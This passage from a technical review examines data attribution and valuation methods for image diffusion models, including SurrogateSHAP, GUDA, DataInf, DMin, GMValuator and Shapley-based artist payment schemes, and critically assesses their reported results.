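The assumption holds fairly well on CIFAR-20, where SurrogateSHAP's utility error was about a third larger than the difference between two seeds. On ArtBench the error was 50% larger than that difference, and on the fashion data it was more than twice as large. The rank correlation between estimated and retrained utilities was 0.94 or higher for both CIFAR-20 utilities, 0.59 for ArtBench, and 0.44 and 0.50 for the two fashion utilities. Even the high CIFAR-20 correlations may partly reflect subset size, since any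 method can predict that a model with two classes will have less variety than one with 18.

All subsets in the LDS test are the same size, which removes that advantage. The next table gives the results in percent, again for random halves of the contributors.

| Method | CIFAR-20, Inception Score | CIFAR-20, FID | ArtBench, aesthetic score | Fashion, diversity | Fashion, perceptual distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
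| DAS, summed over images | 24.70 | 13.59 | −5.66 | 6.35 | 12.31 |
| Leave-one-out | 48.31 | 34.82 | −0.18 | −3.88 | −1.50 |
| Sparsified fine-tuning | 40.0 | −14.1 | 18.85 | 20.34 | 18.57 |
| SurrogateSHAP | 79.7 | 51.21 | 39.0 | 32.41 | 42.60 |

The paper's text gives 44.14% for SurrogateSHAP on ArtBench instead of 39.0%, but SurrogateSHAP led every other method on all five utilities with either figure. It took about 11 minutes per subset on CIFAR-20 and ArtBench, compared with 234 and 129 minutes for training. KernelSHAP did clearly worse with the same estimated utilities, so part of the lead came from the trees.

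Removing the top 20% of artists by SurrogateSHAP value, about 52 people, lowered the aesthetic score by 7.71%, and removing the bottom 20% raised it by 3.62%. When artists were ranked by the aesthetic score of their paintings instead, removing the top or bottom 20% lowered the score by nearly the same amount, 2.36% and 2.40%. The fashion results were less consistent. Removing the top 10% of brands cut diversity by 17.49%, but removing the top 20% cut it by only 0.60%, with a standard deviation of about 7 points across seeds.

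### Why sparsified fine-tuning fell from 61% to 19% on ArtBench

Both studies used the same 5,000 paintings by 258 artists, and their research teams overlap. Sparsified fine-tuning had an LDS of 61.44% in one study and 18.85% in the other, though the experiments differed in several ways.

| Setting | Earlier study | Later study |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The same for every painting | Includes the artist's name |
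| Models used as the reference | LoRA fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
| Utility | 90th percentile of 50 aesthetic scores | Mean of 150 aesthetic scores |
| Subsets used to estimate the values | 1,000 | 700 |

The change of prompt may matter most. In the earlier study, every model received the prompt "a Post-Impressionist painting", so the utility could change only if the training data changed the model. In the later study, a model trained on a subset generates pictures only for the artists in that subset. Dropping an artist removes their prompts as well as their paintings, so the utility can change even if the model hardly does. SurrogateSHAP reproduces the change of prompts exactly. With the single shared prompt, the method would have given every subset the same utility and couldn't have ranked the artists.

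The new reference may also have put sparsified fine-tuning at a disadvantage. Lu and colleagues list the pruned ArtBench model at 2.6 million weights, cut from 5.1 million. Those are the sizes of the LoRA in the earlier study, so the method seems to have approximated full fine-tuning with a pruned LoRA. The switch from a 90th percentile to a mean should have made the utility less noisy and easier to predict, so it probably didn't cause the fall. No experiment changed one setting at a time, and we can't tell from the two LDS values which method would score higher in the earlier setup.

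### Auditing ten hospitals

Shapley values can also help find the source of a fault. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 9,922 magnified photographs of skin lesions from ten hospitals, with the hospital named in each prompt. They ran two classifiers on the generated images, one predicting the patient's sex and one predicting melanoma. Their outputs had a rank correlation of 0.21, although they should have been nearly unrelated. They used this correlation as the utility, so a hospital with a high Shapley value makes the problem worse.

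SurrogateSHAP estimated the values from 100 subsets of hospitals and ranked Hospital 7 highest. Many of its photographs showed body hair, which the study links to male patients, and dark pigment of a kind doctors associate with melanoma. When Lu and colleagues retrained without Hospital 7, the correlation dropped from 0.21 to 0.0005. A simpler rule, removing the hospital whose own labels for sex and melanoma were most strongly correlated, lowered it to 0.11.

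The retraining supports the choice of Hospital 7, but the numbers are less precise than they look. The p-value reported for the first correlation implies a sample of roughly 600 generated images, which gives a standard error of about 0.04. The gap between 0.0005 and 0.11 is then only about two standard errors. The p-value reported for the correlation of 0.0005 is 0.00039, which would require tens of millions of images, so one of the two numbers must be wrong. Lu and colleagues call the drop to 0.11 marginal, though it removes nearly half the correlation.

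A complete leave-one-out test of the ten hospitals would have taken only ten more fine-tuning runs and shown whether any other hospital mattered as much. The audit also suits SurrogateSHAP unusually well because each hospital has its own prompt and the fault probably comes from how one hospital's photographs look.

### Unlearning one group at a time

GUDA, the method of Murata and colleagues, estimates leave-one-out effects for groups, and it explains one generated picture at a time. It starts from the full model and makes a separate copy unlearn each group. A group's score for picture $x$ is

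$$\text{ELBO}(x;\,\theta_{\text{full}}) - \text{ELBO}(x;\,\theta_{-k}),$$

where $\theta_{-k}$ is the copy that has unlearned group $k$. A high score means that the picture becomes less probable without the group. The copies can be made in advance, so a new picture needs only one ELBO calculation per model.

GUDA trains a copy of the model to denoise the group's images towards similar images in the remaining data, with the most weight on the closest. With the five numbers, a copy that had to forget 10 would learn to turn a slightly noisy 10 into a 4. This is meant to imitate a model that had never seen the group, which would treat a noisy image from the group as a noisy version of something in its training data. Simply training the copy to do badly on the group's images would not have that effect. A second term in the loss keeps the copy's predictions on the remaining images close to the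 original model's.

Text-to-image models need a different target, because removing a style also removes the prompts that describe it. For each painting in the style, GUDA keeps the subject of the prompt but replaces the style description with one for another style, for example changing "dynamic forms, energetic" to "grayscale, sketchy, soft shading". It then trains the copy to respond to the old prompt as the original model responds to the new one.

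Murata and colleagues compared the scores with the effects of retraining the model without each group. On CIFAR-10, they treated each of the ten classes as a group and retrained from scratch. They also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on paintings in 60 styles, then repeated the fine-tuning from the same pretrained model 16 times, leaving out a different style each time. The table shows how often each method gave the same result as retraining for which group mattered most to a picture.

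| Method | CIFAR-10, 2,048 pictures | Art styles, 320 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 10% | 6.3% |
| CLIP similarity | 66.2% | 33.8% |
| TRAK, summed over images | 11.8% | not tested |
| D-TRAK, summed over images | 60.9% | not tested |
| DAS, summed over images | 71.6% | not tested |
| Unlearning the generated picture | not tested | 4.7% |
| GUDA | 72.7% | 45.6% |

On CIFAR-10, GUDA's lead over summed DAS scores is about one standard error, too small to settle which is better. Summing can therefore work for groups as large as 5,000 images, at least for finding the most important class. DAS did far worse in the tests on artists and brands, but those tests required it to predict the quality of a model's whole output, while the CIFAR-10 test concerned a single picture. A mismatch between what the scores measure and what the test measures may do more harm than summing.

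The task was also fairly easy, because a generated horse usually depends most on the horse photographs. CLIP similarity alone found the right class for two thirds of the pictures. The art styles were harder to tell apart. GUDA clearly beat CLIP similarity on them, by 12 points, but still picked the wrong style for more than half of the pictures.

The quality of the unlearning limits the accuracy of the scores. When Murata and colleagues replaced the denoising target with one from another unlearning method, agreement with retraining on CIFAR-10 fell from 72.7% to 61.9%. Retraining noise may also limit accuracy. Murata and colleagues compared every method with one retrained model per group, and without a second set of models, we can't tell how often two retraining runs would agree.

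GUDA took about two hours for the CIFAR-10 test, compared with 208 hours for retraining and 35 hours for DAS. The saving was smaller for the art styles, where retraining was only fine-tuning. GUDA took 9 hours there and retraining took 46. GUDA's rankings were much weaker below the top of the list. Their rank correlation with retraining over all the groups was 0.27 on CIFAR-10 and 0.24 for the art styles, so the scores can often identify the main source of a picture but are a poor basis for dividing a payment among all the groups.

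## Evidence from large models that are not retrained

For Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1, the retraining tests repeated only the fine-tuning stage. To measure the effect of images in the original training set, researchers would have to repeat the pretraining too. Wang, Efros and colleagues (2023) consider even one such run too expensive for all but the best-funded organisations in *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*. Researchers therefore check their scores for large models against less direct evidence.

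### Planting an influence and looking for it

Wang and colleagues added training images to a model instead of removing them. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on a known image, the exemplar, and generated new pictures with the fine-tuned model. They then tested whether an attribution method could find the exemplar among a million images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. Because the exemplar certainly changed the model, they know at least one correct answer.

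Each fine-tuning run takes about six minutes and teaches the model to associate the exemplar with a made-up word, V\*. A photograph of a cat gets the caption "V\* cat", and later prompts use that phrase to generate the cat in new scenes or in another medium, such as watercolour. The team fine-tuned 6,930 models on one photograph each and 11,362 on small sets of artworks in a single style.

The first visual searches used existing image features. Later searches used features tuned by training an extra layer to bring each generated picture closer to its exemplar. The table shows the average share of exemplars that appeared in the top ten results, which would be about 0.00001 by chance.

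| Features | Objects, original | Objects, tuned | Styles, original | Styles, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| DINO | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

For objects from classes that the tuning had not covered, the original DINO features found 85% of exemplars from pictures of ordinary scenes but only 57% from pictures whose prompts asked for another medium. The same fine-tuned models produced both sets, so the exemplar's effect on the weights was the same, but the pictures in another medium looked less like it.

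A control experiment suggests that tuning mostly taught the features to detect resemblance. Wang and colleagues captioned real images automatically, generated pictures from those captions with the unmodified Stable Diffusion, and tuned the features on the pairs of real and generated images. These pairs contained no planted influence, but CLIP's recall still rose from 0.271 to 0.359, compared with 0.363 after tuning on the same number of planted examples. DINO's rose from 0.376 to 0.393, compared with 0.406.

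### From fine-tuning to pretraining

The base model had already been trained on photographs of many other cats, and these also affect a picture of the V\* cat, but the benchmark counts them as wrong answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the labels are still useful on average because fine-tuning gives the exemplar extra weight.

That extra weight can be very large. Suppose a training set holds 1,000 copies each of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the trained model is their mean, 4. Adding a single 9 and retraining moves the model to 4.001. Taking 20 gradient steps from the trained model on the 9 alone, with a step size of 0.1, moves it to 8.39. A method could easily detect the second change but miss the first.

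To get closer to ordinary training, the team fine-tuned models on 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 unrelated photographs from MS-COCO. Features that did well on the original benchmark generally did well here too, though less consistently with 1,000 photographs. They concluded that a gap remains between finding exemplars and attributing pictures to a full training set.

Leave-out retraining supports that conclusion. Wang and colleagues' later MS-COCO removal test included features tuned on planted exemplars. Retraining without the 4,000 images that the tuned CLIP features ranked highest raised the loss by 6.9 thousandths, compared with 6.4 for the original CLIP features. With DINO features, the loss rose by 8.1 thousandths with or without tuning. The standard errors were about 0.3 thousandths, so tuning brought no clear benefit.

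The methods also rank differently on the two tests. In the removal test, D-TRAK's choices raised the loss more than those of either set of tuned features. D-TRAK found fewer exemplars than the tuned features on planted objects but did better on planted styles. Unlearning the generated picture did well on both tests. It matched the tuned features on planted objects and clearly beat them on styles, across 400 pictures from 20 fine-tuned models.

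### DataInf and the almost-missing Hessian

Influence functions can score the images in a large model's fine-tuning set if the matrix inverse is easy enough to compute. Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, derived a formula for models fine-tuned with LoRA, where each layer has few weights to train. If $g_i$ is the gradient for training image $i$ in one layer, the formula replaces the inverse of an average with an average of inverses:

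$$\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\big)^{-1} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(I - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{g_i g_i^\top}{\lambda + \|g_i\|^2}\Big).$$

The right side needs only inner products between gradients, so no one has to store or invert a matrix.

DataInf's approximation can be far off. For the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the squared gradients are 9, 4, 1, 0 and 36, and the damping rule in *DataInf* gives $\lambda = 1$. The exact inverse is $1/11$, or 0.09. DataInf gives 0.37, mainly because the number 4 has a gradient of zero and contributes an inverse of 1 to the average. Kwon and colleagues proved that the error is at most proportional to the square of the number of weights in the layer, which is why they recommend the method for LoRA.

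In a layer with thousands of weights, the formula may give nearly the same scores as using no Hessian. Each fraction in the last sum is a matrix whose eigenvalues add up to less than 1, so the same is true of their average. The correction therefore amounts to less than removing one direction out of thousands. Unless many gradients point in similar directions, each layer's score is close to a rescaled inner product of two gradients.

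Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 600 images in three styles (cartoons, pixel art and line sketches) and on three photographs each of 31 subjects. For each held-out picture, they took as many top-ranked training images as there were in its category and counted how many shared its style or subject.

| Test | Chance | Plain inner product | DataInf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same style | 33.3% | 53.3% | 68.7% |
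| Same subject | 3.2% | 21.0% | 31.5% |

DataInf clearly did better, but someone could score 100% on this test just by sorting the images into categories, without using the model.

DataInf compared its scores with exact influence scores on RoBERTa, a smaller language model, because the comparison required too much computation on Stable Diffusion. On one dataset, the correlation was 0.64 with the smallest LoRA, and it generally fell as the LoRA grew. On another, DataInf scored 4,500 examples in 13 seconds, while the exact formula took more than three hours. Even the exact formula only estimates influence, since it does not involve retraining the model.

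Wang and colleagues tested DataInf by retraining a model on MS-COCO without the 4,000 images that DataInf ranked highest. The loss rose by 0.0039, barely more than the 0.0035 increase from removing random images. However, DataInf is best suited to models trained with LoRA, and this model was trained from scratch without it.

### Compressed gradients for two billion weights

In *DMin*, Lin, Lao and Zhao (2024) drop the Hessian. For each training image, they compute the gradient of the loss at several timesteps, scale each gradient to length 1, and add up the inner products with the generated image's gradients. This lets them use all two billion weights of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Without compression, the gradients for 9,288 images at five timesteps would take up 339 terabytes.

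To compress a gradient, DMin shuffles its entries, flips the sign of each with probability one half, splits the entries into groups, and keeps only the sum of each group. It uses the same shuffle and sign flips for every gradient. For example, the gradients (3, 1) and (2, 4) have an inner product of 10. If both entries keep their signs, the sums are 4 and 6, and their product is 24. If only the second entry's sign flips, the sums are 2 and −2, and their product is −4. The average of 24 and −4 is 10, so the compressed inner product is right on average, and using many groups reduces the error.

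With 4,096 groups, the stored gradients shrink to 726 megabytes. Computing the gradients took 330 hours of processor time. DMin could then score the whole fine-tuning set for a new picture in about ten seconds. A nearest-neighbour index found the top five images in about a hundredth of a second.

These figures suggest that storage is no longer the main obstacle to scoring a pretraining set. The compressed gradients for 400 million images would fit in about 32 terabytes, but computing them at the same speed would take about 14 million processor-hours.

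To test the scores, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned models on a combination of six datasets, generated pictures from held-out prompts, and counted how many of the five top-ranked images came from the same dataset as the prompt. The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on the three datasets they used for evaluation.

| Method | Flowers | Lego sets | Magic cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the training set | 1.7% | 0.4% | 16.6% |
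| DataInf, LoRA | 85.6% | 16.5% | 88.3% |
| DMin with full-length, uncompressed gradients, LoRA | 89.7% | 25.9% | 79.4% |
| DMin, LoRA | 89.7% | 60.0% | 98.4% |
| DMin, all weights | 94.9% | 55.3% | 98.8% |

Scaling the gradients to length 1 accounted for most of the difference on Lego sets and Magic cards. Replacing DataInf's inverse matrix with the identity matrix left its results unchanged to four decimal places, which fits the argument that the correction is tiny. DataInf did beat a plain inner product in Kwon and colleagues' tests. This may be because it also rescales each layer by its own damping constant, but neither study tested that explanation.

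The visual-search results look wrong. CLIP similarity returned no flower photographs in its top 100 images, although a random choice would include one or two. In the planted test, however, CLIP found a single exemplar among a million images about a third of the time. The CLIP comparison may therefore have been faulty, so it isn't clear how much better DMin is than a good visual search.

The same-category check also conflicts with the retraining evidence on D-TRAK. For a small model that generates handwritten digits, 13% of D-TRAK's top five images showed the same digit as the generated picture, compared with 80% for DMin and 10% by chance. Yet on other datasets, D-TRAK was often among the better methods at predicting the results of retraining. Either D-TRAK failed on this model, or matching digits is a poor test of influence.

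Lin and colleagues considered leave-one-out retraining impractical for models of this size. But their experiment concerned only the fine-tuning images, so they could have fine-tuned once more without the 40 Lego pictures. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX.1, a much larger model, 100 times.

### Resemblance offered as value

Yang, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *GMValuator*, treat valuation as a matching problem. For each generated picture $j$, their method finds the $k$ most similar training images, measures a perceptual distance $d_{ij}$ to each one, and divides the picture's quality score $q_j$ among them:

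$$V_{ij} = q_j\,\frac{\exp(-d_{ij})}{\sum_{l=1}^{k} \exp(-d_{lj})}.$$

A training image's value is the sum of its shares over all generated pictures. If the distances lie between 0 and 1, no image's share can be more than 2.7 times that of another image on the same list, so the value depends mostly on how many lists an image appears on.

The formula uses no information about how the model learned. Suppose three photographs are at distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 from a generated harbour. They get 44%, 32% and 24% of the credit. If the closest photograph was listed by mistake and was never in the training set, it would still get 44%, even though it could not have affected the model. An illustrator's portraits could get no credit even if they had shaped the harbour's brushwork.

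Yang and colleagues assume that the training set has no duplicates. With duplicates, two copies of one photograph could both have high values even though one copy would have been enough to train the model.

To justify using similarity, they split the aeroplanes in CIFAR-10 into two halves and trained a GAN on one. On a two-dimensional map of image features, the generated aeroplanes overlapped more with that half. However, they had used such a map to choose halves that didn't overlap, so the result shows that the GAN imitated the half it was trained on but provides little evidence about the effect of individual images.

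The other tests didn't involve retraining either. Of the 30 images that GMValuator ranked highest for each picture, 78% had the right class on CIFAR-10 and 77% on ImageNet. On celebrity faces, 99% of the top five matched the generated person's gender. The method also gave low values to 100 digits with added noise, as expected when few generated digits look noisy.

Resemblance and effect probably conflict in one case from Terashita and colleagues' GAN experiments. When the generator drew too many 1s, many of the harmful training images were 1s. GMValuator would tend to give those 1s high values because so many of the generated digits resembled them.

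### Removing an artist's name from the prompt

Some payment proposals use resemblance in the Shapley formula. In *Shapley Values-Powered Framework for Fair Reward Split in Content Produced by GenAI*, Glinsky and Sokolsky (2024) of Dataxide propose splitting the sale price of each generated picture. They treat the artist and Stable Diffusion as two players and use CLIP similarity to the finished picture as the utility.

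The artist's utility alone, $v(a)$, is the similarity of the artist's closest original works. The model's utility alone, $v(m)$, is the similarity of pictures it makes from the same prompt without the artist's name. Together they score 1, and neither scores 0, so the artist's Shapley value is

$$\phi_a = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(a) + 1 - v(m)\big].$$

For the prompt "a woman, by Alena Aenami", the artist gets 74% and the model's developers get 26% of the revenue from a sale shared only between them.

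The model has still been trained on the artist's paintings when the prompt omits the artist's name. Pictures made without the name may therefore draw on what the model learned from that artist, and the formula would credit those similarities to the developers. The 74% depends on how closely the picture resembles the artist's work and how much the name changed it. It doesn't estimate what a model trained without the artist's work would have produced.

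Another of their examples shows that resemblance is different from influence. Stable Diffusion didn't recognise the name Andrzej Dybowski, so adding it to the prompt "a knight" hardly changed the pictures. The artist still got a share, because CLIP gives even unrelated pictures a similarity well above zero. With invented similarities of 0.5 to the artist's paintings and 0.95 to the pictures made without the name, the artist would get 27.5%.

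Glinsky and Sokolsky therefore give nothing to artists whose names the model doesn't recognise. They tested their automatic filter on a public list of 1,789 names and report that it was right about 93% of the time. But volunteers had marked 1,649 of those names as recognised, so a filter that accepted every name would have been right for 92% of the list. An unrecognised name also doesn't prove that the artist's paintings had no effect, since the model may have been trained on them with captions that left out the name.

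### Payments fitted to human judgement

In *AME*, Shi, Pei and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to everyone involved in making a picture, including suppliers of training images, developers of base models, and people who fine-tune models or write prompts. The utility is again CLIP similarity to the finished picture. They calculate Shapley values separately for each stage of production and give less weight to stages further from the result.

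Some of these utilities come from generating images with a component missing, which is closer to a leave-out test than comparing finished images is. Others are set by rule. For example, a base model alone scores zero in the training stage, and training images alone are scored by their similarity to the result.

The framework also reduces the gains of contributors who score poorly alone, but only in groups of one or two. This prevents people who contributed nothing from earning money when CLIP overstates similarity. The adjustment also means the results are no longer true Shapley values, because the Shapley formula weights gains only by group size.

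100 volunteers looked at two finished pictures and examples of each contributor's work, then judged how much each contributor mattered. The adjustments raised the Shapley values' rank correlation with these judgements from 0.79 to 0.83 for the first picture and from 0.72 to 0.84 for the second. The second picture showed almost no claymation style. The claymation model's share of the credit within its stage was 5.0% under ordinary Shapley values, 1.2% under the adjusted version, and 1.0% according to the volunteers.

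Shi and colleagues tuned the adjustments to match these same volunteers' judgements, which partly explains the close agreement. The volunteers also judged by what they could see and had no way to know which training images had changed the model's weights, so a payment that matches their intuition could still reward the wrong supplier.

The proposed payment system uses blockchain contracts, which can prove that a payment followed the formula but not that the formula measured influence. Shi and colleagues ran the contracts on a local test network and simulated whether computing providers would cheat. The simulation included random checks on 10% of tasks, deposits that providers could lose for cheating, and reputation scores, and the providers ended up honest 95.7% of the time.

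These tests don't show how the system would work with real money. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't deployed the incentive system and that their licensing model doesn't fully cover the legal requirements of different countries. They also describe the payment rules of existing licensing platforms, such as Bria, as opaque. If they are opaque, outsiders can't check whether those payments reflect influence, resemblance or something else.
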